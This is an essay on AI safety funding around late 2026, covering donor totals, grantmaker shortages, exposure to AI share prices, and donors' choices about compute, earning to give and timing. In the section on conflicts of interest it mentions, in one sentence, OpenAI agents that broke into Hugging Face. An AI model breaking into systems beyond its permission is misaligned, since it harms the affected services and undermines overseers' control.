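Some spending also has to come first. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, which makes money today worth more than money in two years. Resolution thinks now is the time to start because coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025 and models have begun to produce new mathematics. Much of its early work will be mundane, such as writing instructions for agents and building ways for one company's model to check another's. A group that has done this work can use better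 agents as soon as they arrive.

It therefore makes sense for donors to pay early for people, tests and software, and to delay large agent runs on questions that will still matter next year. The exceptions are urgent questions that today's agents can answer well and whose answers people can check.

Better research agents could also make AI more dangerous. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, researchers who recently joined the nonprofit worry that research on automation could improve general AI capabilities and leave less time to solve alignment. Their best guess is that Resolution will avoid such work and only make better use of existing models.

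## Has AI safety been short of money or of people?

Coefficient Giving says it has more promising projects than people to work on them, a complaint nearly as old as the field. Since 2015, funders and career advisers have named people as the main shortage, then money, then people again. Most of these changes followed gains or losses by a few very rich donors.

### More money than people to spend it

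In 2017, donors gave around $9 million to AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. That would have employed 45 researchers at the $200,000 a year assumed in earlier examples. But funders could have spent far more. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, had billions of dollars to give away through what is now Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours therefore told its readers that people were scarcer than money, though it later stressed that it meant particular kinds of people, such as experienced researchers and managers.

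In 2021 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, across all its causes, and that the movement was spending about $420 million a year. At that rate the money would last more than a century. On these figures, someone who could find good uses for the existing money would have made far more difference than another donor of ordinary means.

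However, the $46 billion was only loosely "committed". Much of it was the market value of shares, mainly in Facebook and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, that their owners intended to give away eventually.

### Did AI groups come to spend like physics laboratories?

In the same year, however, Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, predicted that AI groups would come to spend like physics laboratories, on expensive equipment as well as salaries. If safety groups did the same, the field could run short of money even if it also had too few people.

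AI companies now spend far more than CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. CERN's budget is over a billion Swiss francs a year, while Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026.

The forecast has been less accurate for safety groups outside the companies. Some projects fit it, such as *Deep Ignorance* with its $476,000 computing contract, and Resolution's $160 million grant allows for heavy spending on tokens. But Epoch AI's compute grant was small compared with its general funding, and employers' main expense for the assessors now working inside OpenAI is salaries. Universities could not have kept up with the companies, because their research budgets grew far more slowly than the compute used to train notable models.

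Physicists also share their largest machines, which governments pay for. AI researchers have some public supercomputers, such as Isambard-AI, but companies own most of the largest AI machines and decide who may use them. A safety group can therefore need a large machine and be unable to get access to one.

### The money disappears

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, set up a charitable fund in early 2022 that planned to give away at least $100 million that year. It gave part of its budget to regrantors, individuals who could recommend grants on their own judgement. FTX went bankrupt in November, after using its customers' deposits, and the fund's staff resigned. Grantees lost money the fund had promised them, and some worried that courts would make them return what they had already received.

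Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, also lost about two-thirds of their value in 2022. So the two largest fortunes behind Todd's estimate shrank in the same year, one through fraud and the other through an ordinary market decline.

In July 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that alignment grantmaking had become limited by funding. He said grantmakers had told him for years that they had money left over after funding everything they found promising, but that this had reversed within a month or two. He relied mostly on word of mouth, and gave as examples two funds, Lightspeed Grants and the Long-Term Future Fund, which he had heard could not pay for all the good applications they received.

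That is fair evidence about two small funds but weak evidence about the field, because the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, had a different problem. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, said that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its technical grants over a year or two, and that it had struggled to hire more. It also looked for opportunities it was missing and was surprised to find so few excellent "shovel-ready" projects. A researcher who applied to a small fund in 2023 could therefore have gone unfunded while the largest funder still had plenty of money.

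The Long-Term Future Fund's later history also suggests that money was not its only difficulty. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey of the field's donors by a nonprofit funding platform, records that the fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. The fund closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million unspent. Its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy.

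### How much do funders spend now?

Donations from the 13 funders in Manifund's table add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals count some money twice because some of these funders give to one another. Several of the 2026 figures are also Manifund's guesses. The 2025 total is about 63 times what donors gave in 2017, a rise of roughly 68 per cent a year, though part of that rise may come from better counting.

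Coefficient Giving gave $409 million in 2025, or 72 per cent of the total, through its two funds that cover AI and other catastrophic risks. It expects to give about $1 billion in 2026, but its public database showed only $287 million for that year by mid-October. Three large grants missing from the database, to Resolution, Redwood Research and a new institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, bring the public total to about $530 million. The rest of the $1 billion may consist of grants that Coefficient has not published or had not yet made.

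It is harder to tell how much the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, spends on AI safety. Manifund expects it to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026. In June the foundation said it was finalising over $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes model safety but also defence against biological and cyber attacks. By 1 November it had not published a list of these grants. Across all its programmes, including medicine, it had approved more than $750 million in grants by late September but paid out less than $200 million.

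Smaller funders have also grown quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $35 million in 2025 and expects to give $64 million in 2026. The German investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years. Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors split the cost of projects they agree on, has decided its first round of grants, which Manifund puts at about $45 million.

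All of this is small compared with what companies spend on AI. In his talk *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, put AI spending at 100 to 1,000 times safety spending. Society therefore puts little into safety, but this doesn't mean that safety groups could use more, since the ratio would also be high if the field had no good projects left to fund.

### Money that donors may give later

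Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report that the company raised more than $80 billion, the most in any such sale. Anthropic can spend that money on chips. Donors who were early investors or employees benefit separately, because the listing lets them sell their own shares, usually after a waiting period of some months. Moskovitz was an early investor, and the Times expected his stake to be worth billions. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company was worth $1 trillion by the end of November.

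Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, though the pledges are not legally binding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also written that employees have pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company has promised to match. These pledges leave open when the money will reach charities and which ones will get it.

The largest figure in circulation is a projection by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that if the new donors spent 10 per cent of their assets a year, they would give roughly $40 billion annually, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. American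 law requires a private foundation to pay out only about 5 per cent a year, which would come to $18.5 billion.

The $40 billion would also have to cover every cause these donors care about. It equals about 6 per cent of the $617.2 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Some of the new donors have priorities other than AI safety. Fortune describes a campaign for farm animals that raised $2.3 million, partly through informal dinners for employees at AI companies. If 5 per cent of the $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would gain $2 billion a year, slightly more than all 13 funders expect to give in 2026.

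| | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteen funders, 2025 | $570 million | Spent or granted |
| Thirteen funders, 2026 | $1.85 billion | Expected |
| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | Under $200 million | Paid by September 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | Over $750 million | Approved by September 2026 |
| Beckers's fund | €50 million over three to seven years | Pledged |
| Anthropic's co-founders, all causes | 80 per cent of their wealth | Pledged, not binding |
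| New AI wealth, all causes | $40 billion a year | Projected |

Only the first and third rows describe money that funders had already given or formally granted. Calling AI safety rich because of the last row is like relying on FTX's shares in 2021, though Anthropic, unlike FTX, now has a public share price and audited accounts.

### When a hiring problem is also a money problem

METR said in a fundraising appeal that the central constraint on its research was finding excellent researchers and engineers. It added that fundraising limited its hiring "to some degree", because AI companies were offering much higher pay. An organisation asking for donations has a reason to say it needs money, so the claim about fundraising deserves some caution. The claim that finding people was the central constraint is more convincing, because it weakens the appeal.

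The two statements can both be true, because offering new staff more can mean raising pay for existing staff too. Suppose an evaluator employs 50 people at $200,000 each and wants to hire ten more, who will come only for $250,000. If it pays the newcomers more than their colleagues, the colleagues will soon ask for the same. Paying all 60 people $250,000 would increase the payroll from $10 million to $15 million, so each new hire would cost $500,000. The director could then truthfully say both that the group can't find people at the pay it offers and that it can't afford them.

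Money can fix the shortage of people if low pay is what keeps them away, and another $5 million a year is less than 0.3 per cent of what funders expect to give in 2026. More money won't help if suitable people don't exist, or if they would rather build models than test them. Higher pay at one nonprofit also draws some of its recruits from others, which doesn't enlarge the field. Resolution admits that its own hiring may worsen the shortage. This is good evidence, because the admission doesn't help its standing with other groups.

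A rough comparison suggests that AI safety is now shorter of people than of money. In a 2026 discussion of grantmaking, Marcus Abramovitch, who directs some of Manifund's grants, extrapolated from earlier counts to about 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety. Employing all of them at $200,000 each would cost $280 million a year, about 15 per cent of expected giving. A Coefficient grantmaker thought the count was too low. Even with three times as many people, the payroll would be $840 million, and many of these people work for companies or governments that already pay them.

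The comparison leaves out compute, human data and offices, and some 2026 grants cover several years of work. Even so, it makes a field-wide shortage of salary money implausible. The 2026 budget makes sense only if funders expect to bring in many new people or to spend heavily on something else, most likely compute.

### Is the scarce person a grantmaker?

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that the field lacked people to give the money away. He said that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, he said, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

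The benefit of hiring one more grantmaker is therefore making grants sooner, which is worth less than the full $30 million. If a year's delay makes a grant 20 per cent less useful, avoiding the delay is worth $6 million, or $3 million if other funders would have paid for half of the projects anyway. Even the lower figure is many times a grantmaker's salary.

Muehlhauser's post was a job advertisement, so it is worth looking for other evidence. 80,000 Hours says that several funders told it the same thing, but Coefficient is its main funder, and a former Coefficient employee wrote its career guide. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page is more independent evidence. The research group has $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give to other researchers, but it considers only people whom established experts have nominated, because it lacks the capacity to evaluate more. Coefficient's actions are also evidence.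 It closed a general call for proposals in AI governance to free its staff for other work, and extended the deadline for the grantmaking jobs because too few people had applied.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was not persuaded. He named five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires part-time evaluators who spend a month or two looking into such groups and then direct millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't.

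Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have a budget gap. It may want other donors so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient alone. It may have worthwhile uses for more money that don't meet Coefficient's standard. Or it may have found new uses since its last grant, or be waiting its turn for review. He also said that most of the new staff's time would go into "active" grantmaking, in which a grantmaker identifies a gap, designs an organisation to fill it and recruits a founder. This takes much longer than judging applications.

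Only some of these reasons describe a shortage of grantmakers. That shortage affects a group waiting for review, but not one that falls below Coefficient's standard. A group that wants a second donor lacks money from outside Coefficient, so another donor could help it immediately, however much money Coefficient has.

Abramovitch objected for a different reason. The field had about 50 full-time grantmakers, or one for every 28 people and roughly every three organisations of ordinary size, and he thought a grantmaker should be able to handle more. The Coefficient grantmaker replied that the number of people already in the field was the wrong comparison, because much of the job is to bring in new ones. Abramovitch, himself a grantmaker, answered that if grantmakers can provide money more easily than they can find uses for it, perhaps some of them should leave and run projects themselves.

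Another commenter asked why Coefficient did not investigate each grant less thoroughly. Julian Hazell, who had left Coefficient for another funder, replied in June that funders were already less thorough than a year earlier. A funder that checks less accepts more mistakes in return for speed, which makes sense when its money is growing faster than its staff. Coefficient also halved its general standard for grants in 2026, which a funder short of money would not do. It used to look for grants that did at least 2,000 times as much good per dollar as giving the dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and now accepts 1,000 times. The standard covers all its causes, though, and the good done by AI safety grants can rarely be measured that precisely.

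### What happened when more money arrived

Grant rounds in 2026 are better evidence of whether money or people were scarce than opinions are. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main round. Moskovitz then joined Tallinn as a second donor, and the fund recommended $63 million across 115 grants, on the advice of 12 part-time evaluators. Lightcone Commons also relied on part-time evaluators, and its first round grew to about $45 million from an expected $15–25 million.

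This supports Alexander, since part-time evaluators found uses for far more money than anyone had planned. But nobody yet knows how good the grants were. The chief executive of the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds said that confusion had delayed decisions and that some applications the evaluators had recommended never received money.

A much smaller funding round points to a shortage of cash. grantmaking.ai, a new programme at Manifund, had $1 million and received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91 and it funded 33, at an average of about $30,000, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from it. Funding all 58 at the same average would have cost about $1.8 million, less than Coefficient expects to give away per day in 2026. The field had enough money for these projects, but it was held elsewhere and no one had arranged to transfer it to the programme.

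For small projects, the gap seems to be closing. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that Coefficient Giving supports, had made 1,276 grants by November, nearly all in 2026, and takes five days on average to decide on its smallest. Founders who can use large sums may now be the scarcer resource. Coefficient's *Project Tailwind*, a call for new AI safety organisations that opened in September, refers to critical problems "that no one owns". Manifund lists the sums on offer, from $200,000 for an early idea to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to expand. By mid-October, Coefficient's careers page, which had been advertising for grantmakers in the spring, listed no open roles and directed would-be founders to Tailwind.

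In late 2026, AI safety as a whole is shorter of experienced researchers, founders and people who can judge them than of money. Money is scarce mainly for groups that the large funders have not reviewed, do not rate highly enough or cannot support alone. A funder with $200 million on offer and no organisation to give it to is short of people in the sense that 80,000 Hours meant in 2015, although a founder who took up the offer would soon have to buy whatever the work needed.

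### What if AI shares fall?

All this assumes that funding continues. Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund account for about 71 per cent of the giving expected in 2026. Coefficient mainly spends Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, Moskovitz also gave $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million, and both he and Tallinn are backing Lightcone Commons. The 13 funders therefore draw on far fewer than 13 independent sources of money.

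In October, before Anthropic's listing, Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading AI companies were to lose, say, 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. About five people who knew the field commented. One thought the chance was "not that low" and would have guessed higher than the 10 per cent they said Claude had given. Nobody offered a model to support these estimates, so they are best read as evidence that informed people take the possibility seriously.

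Chen also asked how exposed the field's funders were to AI. The OpenAI Foundation and employees of AI companies plainly hold much of their wealth in AI. He suspected Tallinn and Moskovitz were heavily exposed too. Both were early investors in Anthropic, and Moskovitz made his first fortune from a company that now spends heavily on AI.

Shared exposure matters even if it leaves the average loss unchanged. Suppose ten donors give equal amounts, and each has a 10 per cent chance of losing 80 per cent of what it can give. The expected loss is 8 per cent of the total, whether or not the donors' losses are linked. If the losses are independent, total giving has about a 1 in 600 chance of falling by 40 per cent or more, because at least five donors would have to be hit. If all ten own the same kind of shares, total giving has a 1 in 10 chance of falling by 80 per cent at once, which would leave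 no donor able to rescue the organisations that the others had dropped.

If the three largely exposed funders cut their 2026 giving by 80 per cent and the others gave as planned, the total would fall from $1.85 billion to about $800 million, which is still more than in 2025. If every funder made the same cut, the total would fall to $370 million, about two-thirds of the 2025 figure. In both cases, organisations that had hired based on their 2026 budgets would have to shrink, though grants already paid for several years ahead would lessen the effect.

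Diversification may not offer much protection. Some Anthropic employees told one of Chen's commenters that an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy, though the commenter did not know whether they were right. Scherer (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO is a matter of Wall Street vs Main Street*, also warned that a loss of confidence in AI could put tens of trillions of dollars of assets at risk. AI-linked shares and bonds had already fallen sharply in the weeks before that article appeared on 9 November, but this was not the crash Chen had in mind, since Anthropic made its record sale ten days later.

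Another reply to Chen was that a crash might not matter, because funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled. This depends on why the shares fell. If models stopped improving, researchers would have more time, and delaying an experiment would do little harm. But shares can also fall because companies compete away their profits, as in the price war over frontier models in November 2026, and this would not by itself make the models less capable. Chen gave the example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival. Safety research would then be as urgent as before but have much less funding.

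This funding also creates a conflict of interest. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' value. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient. No one has shown that this affected its findings, but a funder whose wealth rises with AI shares would lose money if a grantee's report led to strict regulation.

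Some organisations have tried to stay independent of AI companies. Coefficient said in October that, to keep its policy grants independent of the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in, it would by default donate its shares in them to a malaria charity. METR said in its fundraising appeal that it had not accepted payment from frontier AI companies for running evaluations. The Astralis Foundation, a European funder that expects to raise about $100 million in 2026, goes further and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. It therefore cannot accept direct gifts from what may soon be the largest group of new donors.

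Some people in the field are uneasy about the new wealth because they remember 2022. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) notes that effective altruism is still reckoning with Bankman-Fried's downfall. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) sees signs of a return to that year's "freewheeling" grantmaking. Young, who evaluates grants for Lightcone Commons, was asking about badly chosen grants rather than fraud. A funder that rushes to spend before a crash is more likely to repeat those mistakes, but waiting may leave it with less to spend.

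A crash would also make safety research cheaper. Chip rents would probably fall, as they began to in November when servers went unsold, and AI companies would find it harder to outbid nonprofits for researchers. A group that spends most of its budget on rented compute could cut its orders within weeks and buy more per dollar afterwards. A group that has doubled its staff would first have to lay off people, some of whom would not come back.

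## What follows for donors and people who earn to give?

Donors have to act before they know whether AI shares will fall. Two earlier discussions cover much of what they need to consider, though later events have made parts of both out of date.

### What has changed since 2024?

Benjamin Todd made the case for giving in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, which he wrote in late 2024 after advising on a grant round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He argued that funding had not kept up with the field's growth since ChatGPT. More than half of the philanthropic funding came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, which had stopped supporting several categories of grantees, including many Republican-leaning think tanks. Todd guessed that groups in these categories had access to only about a quarter of the available money and had to meet a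 standard 1.5 to 3 times as high as the one for other applicants.

One of his suggestions was METR. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) had announced new funding for METR that October, so it had money for the near future. But its compute budget was growing very rapidly, and Good Ventures had not supported it recently.

Todd also expected other donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, which made it more valuable to give right away. He seems to have been right about total funding, since the funders Manifund tracks expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Coefficient Giving, which directs Good Ventures' money, still accounts for over half of that total, so a group it avoids probably still has few other funders to turn to.

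The case for METR has changed more. Because AI companies give METR free tokens, a new donation might not pay for compute at all. In June 2026 METR credited donors with helping it hire researchers from leading PhD programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit. METR now refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. When its founder appealed for funds on the Effective Altruism Forum, it still accepted gifts from most of these employees, provided they made up less than half of its funding. The change makes donors who work elsewhere harder to replace, at a time when many employees of those companies are becoming rich.

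The 2026 forum discussion was about how much compute spending effective altruists should accept. The person who opened it pointed out that $5,000 or $10,000 is as much as some donors give in a year, and could go to charities that save lives cheaply. They also thought employers consider carefully whom to hire, while hardly anyone asks what a single experiment is for. The most direct reply was that people cost far more than compute, so $10,000 of compute could hardly determine whether a project was worth doing.

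That reply works when compute is a small part of the cost. If a project needs $100,000 of staff time and $10,000 of compute, the compute bill changes the funding decision only for someone who values the results at between $100,000 and $110,000. Ahlqvist and colleagues spent $232,000 on compute and perhaps $300,000 on staff time. A project like theirs could easily be worth more than its salaries but less than the full $532,000. AI agents weaken the reply further, because a team pays for their labour as compute. The poster's demand for a reason becomes more sensible as compute's share of the cost grows, though there is no fixed sum above which compute stops being worth buying.

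Another respondent opposed compute-based experiments at almost any price, arguing that AI companies already run many of them and that they cannot prepare anyone for a "sharp left turn". In that scenario, AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas, but the training that kept models well behaved fails to carry over. If the respondent is right, we can learn little about dangerous models from experiments on today's models, and even a $5 experiment is a waste. Cheaper compute can't settle this disagreement because it is about which research works.

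### Would someone else have paid?

A gift counts only for what would not have happened without it. Let *p* be the probability that another funder would have paid for the same project, *v* the good that a dollar does there, and *u* the good that the other funder does with a dollar it gets to keep. Each donated dollar then achieves

(1 − *p*)*v* + *pu*

Suppose *v* is 1 and *u* is only 0.2, because the other funder has more money than its staff can give out and would leave most of the saving unspent for a while. If *p* is 0.5, the dollar does 60 cents' worth of good. That rises to 92 cents for a project that no large funder has looked at, where *p* is 0.1, and falls to 28 cents for one that a large funder was about to approve, where *p* is 0.9.

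If the other funder could use the saved dollar equally well, *u* would be 1 and the gift would achieve a full dollar's worth of good whatever *p* is. Replaceability therefore matters most when large funders have too few grantmakers to spend the saved money well. This shortage also makes them more likely to have overlooked something good, so small donors can do very well or rather badly in the same year.

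Sometimes another funder starts supporting a group only later. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, regrets not having given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it. A gift can also replace an organisation's own money. If a group had already set aside $50,000 for compute, a $50,000 gift "for compute" lets it spend its own money on something else. Many donors cannot restrict their gifts to compute anyway. According to METR's *Why donate?*, gifts through its recommended platform are unrestricted.

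### What would $5,000, $50,000 or $5 million buy?

At the prices used earlier, each sum would buy any one of the following:

| | $5,000 | $50,000 | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 time at $3.99 an hour | 1,250 GPU-hours | 12,500 GPU-hours | 1.25 million GPU-hours |
| Frontier model input at $8 per million tokens | 625 million tokens | 6.25 billion tokens | 625 billion tokens |
| Human baselines, three successes each | One 8-hour task | Two 40-hour tasks | 227 forty-hour tasks |
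| Staff at $200,000 a year | 50 hours | Three months | 25 years |

A donation of $5,000 would cover the compute for several of the cheaper studies described earlier, including the 1,000 GPU-hours behind *In-Training Defenses*. But a researcher who needs that much compute can ask Thinking Machines for credits, or BlueDot Impact for a small grant. The donor would probably add more by paying for something that credits can't buy, such as an expert to check 500 answers that a model has graded.

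Or the donor could back someone funders don't know. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz advises giving where one has local knowledge. For example, someone who has worked with a graduate student for a year knows things that a grantmaker would struggle to learn from an application.

A $50,000 gift for compute at MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers by pairing them with mentors, would quite likely replace somebody else's contribution. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists one gift of exactly $50,000 in 2025, alongside about $20 million from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. Those two funders could have replaced that gift by giving about 0.25% more. AI companies have also given MATS credits or model access, worth an estimated $35,000 from Anthropic in 2024, $100,000 from Google in 2025 and $120,000 from OpenAI in 2026.

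The 58 projects that grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed but did not fund look like a better choice. They cost $30,000 on average, so the gift would pay for one project and two-thirds of another. Because they went unfunded, *p* should be fairly low, though some may have found other backers since.

The donor could also pay for the $30,000 fine-tuning study budgeted earlier, plus five weeks of a researcher's time. Credits from Thinking Machines might cover the training costs instead.

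METR wanted about $5 million for one line of work in 2026. After paying for the 100 forty-hour tasks budgeted earlier, it would have $1.6 million left, enough to run about 18 models on those tasks six times each or to employ eight researchers for a year. AI companies already give METR tokens, so the remaining money would be better spent on researchers.

METR's named supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute, and any of them might provide the money if the donor did not. Coefficient Giving is not a named supporter, and METR does not accept donations from the new millionaires at frontier companies. The field's richest sources of money are therefore unlikely to replace this gift.

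A donor giving this much can also afford advice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 12 part-time evaluators recommended $63 million in grants, or more than $5 million per evaluator. Two months of an evaluator's time would cost about $33,000 at the usual salary, less than 1 per cent of the donor's gift.

### Research or a well-paid job?

Two hypothetical people could each either work in AI safety or earn to give. The first is a good researcher. A funder would be willing to pay $600,000 for a year of work as good as theirs, but the job pays $200,000. If they turned it down, the next-best candidate would do half as well for the same salary. An AI company would also hire them. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* describes pay at AI companies as often in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars, so this person could give away, say, $250,000 a year.

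The other person has no particular talent for research. They could get a junior research post, but if they didn't take it, someone equally good would. In their current career, they could give $100,000 a year. Assume each donated dollar does 60 cents' worth of good, as in the middle case above.

| | Good researcher | Person without research ability |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year's research | $600,000 | $200,000 |
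| Value of the next-best candidate's year | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Gain from doing research | $300,000 | $0 |
| Yearly donation | $250,000 | $100,000 |
| Gain from earning to give | $150,000 | $60,000 |

The researcher should do research, and the other person should earn to give. But the researcher should earn to give instead if the next-best candidate is more than three-quarters as good. If that candidate would do 90 per cent as well, for example, research gains only $60,000 a year, and the donation is worth more than twice that. Such close substitutes may be common among junior researchers, because *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds that the field trains many of them but lacks senior people to mentor them.

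For the second person, the key assumption is that research is the only kind of direct work. Suppose they could run an organisation's operations, a job worth $400,000 a year to a funder, and the next-best candidate would be 80 per cent as good. Taking the job would add $80,000 a year in value, which is more than the donation. METR's recent hires suggest that organisations look for such people.

An employer's matching scheme can also change the result. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), Anthropic matches newer employees' pledges of shares to charity one for one, and longer-serving employees' pledges three for one. A one-for-one match turns the researcher's $250,000 into $500,000, and at 60 cents on the dollar, earning to give then does as much good as research. With a three-for-one match, it does twice as much. This ignores any good or harm the job itself does, which could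 easily outweigh the donation if the job is to make models more capable. The 60-cent figure may also be too high, because many colleagues will be giving to similar causes at the same time.

In *Philanthropy Needs Ambitious Projects Immediately*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) advises against earning to give because so much new money is coming, and recommends joining a new organisation or, better still, founding one. If the new money halves the value of each donated dollar, the researcher has a much stronger case for doing research. The second person's donation would still be worth $30,000 a year, which is more than they would add by taking a research post that someone else would fill equally well.

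AI safety groups can still be short of money. The leader of Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, wrote in *Forethought has room for more funding* that a hiring round might find more good candidates than the group could pay. The round was not finished, so this was a forecast. But a donor who doesn't do research could in effect hire a researcher by funding one of those candidates.

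A crash in AI shares would strengthen the case for earning to give. If it doubled the value of each donated dollar from 60 cents to $1.20, the researcher's $250,000 donation would again match the value of doing research. But someone who earned that money at an AI company might no longer have it to give, so the people best placed to help after a crash are those whose income doesn't depend on AI.

### Give now or wait?

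In December 2025 Kaufman argued for giving before Anthropic's new donors arrived. Suppose other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a donor has $200,000 to give. If the donor splits it evenly, the totals are $1.1 million and $10.1 million. Moving the second $100,000 to this year adds 9 per cent to this year's total and takes 1 per cent from next year's. If every doubling of the budget does the same amount of good, that $100,000 does nearly nine times as much good this year as it would next year.

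Anthropic listed sooner than a prediction market cited in the post had implied, but most of the money has not been paid out. Canelakes puts the charitable commitments of the company and its employees at about $144 billion at the share price of 23 November. About half of that is in a company fund with no timetable for paying out. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, which Pollard (2026) also reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The co-founders may have to keep most of theirs until November 2027. Even then, donors can put shares into donor-advised funds, which have no annual payout requirement.

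Marcus Abramovitch doubts that much of the founders' money will ever be donated, because few people who promise to give away a fortune do so. In the comments on the post by Bentham's Bulldog, he proposed an even bet that Dario Amodei would report less than $1 billion in donations before June 2027. Abramovitch could win that bet whatever Amodei intends, because of the restrictions on selling.

Large funders can reduce the advantage of giving early by spending more before the new donors arrive, as one commenter suggested to Kaufman. Coefficient seems to have done so in 2026, when it halved its standard for grants and planned to more than double its giving. If the new fortunes bring AI safety an extra $2 billion in 2027, total giving will roughly double. By Kaufman's reasoning, a dollar given now would do about twice as much good as a dollar given next year, a much smaller advantage than in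 the original example.

Money can also come too late. *Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more* puts at least a 50 per cent chance on transformative AI arriving within one to six years (AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did). A 50 per cent chance over six years is about 11 per cent a year if the yearly risk is constant, or 50 per cent in the first year if all the risk falls then.

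The table combines these effects with changing prices. It shows how much a dollar achieves if the donor keeps it for a year, compared with 1 for a dollar spent now. It assumes that total giving doubles as above and that money is useless once transformative AI arrives.

| What the dollar buys | Price after a year | 11% chance of being too late | 50% chance of being too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labour of a fixed quality | A fifth to a tenth of today's | 2.1 to 4.3 | 1.2 to 2.4 |
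| Rented chips | Unchanged | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Staff | 5% higher | 0.41 | 0.23 |

Waiting is better only for spending on AI labour, and only when last year's quality is good enough. For salaries, human baselines and rented chips, giving now is better under all these assumptions. Even if total giving did not grow and the chance of being too late were 11 per cent, a dollar saved to rent chips later would achieve only 0.89 times as much as a dollar given now.

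A few donors may want to save for a much larger purchase. Todd noted in 2024 that good opportunities to put large sums into alignment research might come later, and AI agents make that more plausible. A long wait could be worthwhile if it lets donors buy a lot of AI labour just as it becomes most useful. But by then, chip rents might have risen as much as Dwarkesh Patel's argument implies, and companies might reserve their best models for internal use. Bentham's Bulldog used to suggest saving but has changed position, expecting new donors to fund many of the best opportunities soon.

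### Who else gains when a donor buys compute?

A researcher who tests Claude usually pays Anthropic for the tokens. *Pause AI / Veganish*, a forum comment, doubts that a safety-minded company causes less risk per dollar it receives than its rivals, and compares buying from one to buying from a slightly more thoughtful factory farm. The sums are tiny for the companies. The full $232,000 that Ahlqvist and colleagues spent on compute equals between five and six minutes of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure. This answers the worry about speeding up AI development, but not the objection to doing business with these companies at all.

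When an AI company provides free tokens, an evaluator doesn't have to pay the company but becomes more dependent on it. Donors who care mostly about independence may therefore prefer to pay for tokens. Those who object to funding the companies can support work on open-weight models, though the money spent renting chips will still go to Nvidia and the cloud providers.

Compute-heavy safety research may also make AI more capable. Epoch AI acknowledges on its *Funders* page that many of its projects may advance the technology, including its work on scaling laws and the mathematics benchmark it built with OpenAI. Epoch describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good and chooses projects to improve public understanding, so it may not share a donor's desire for slower progress.

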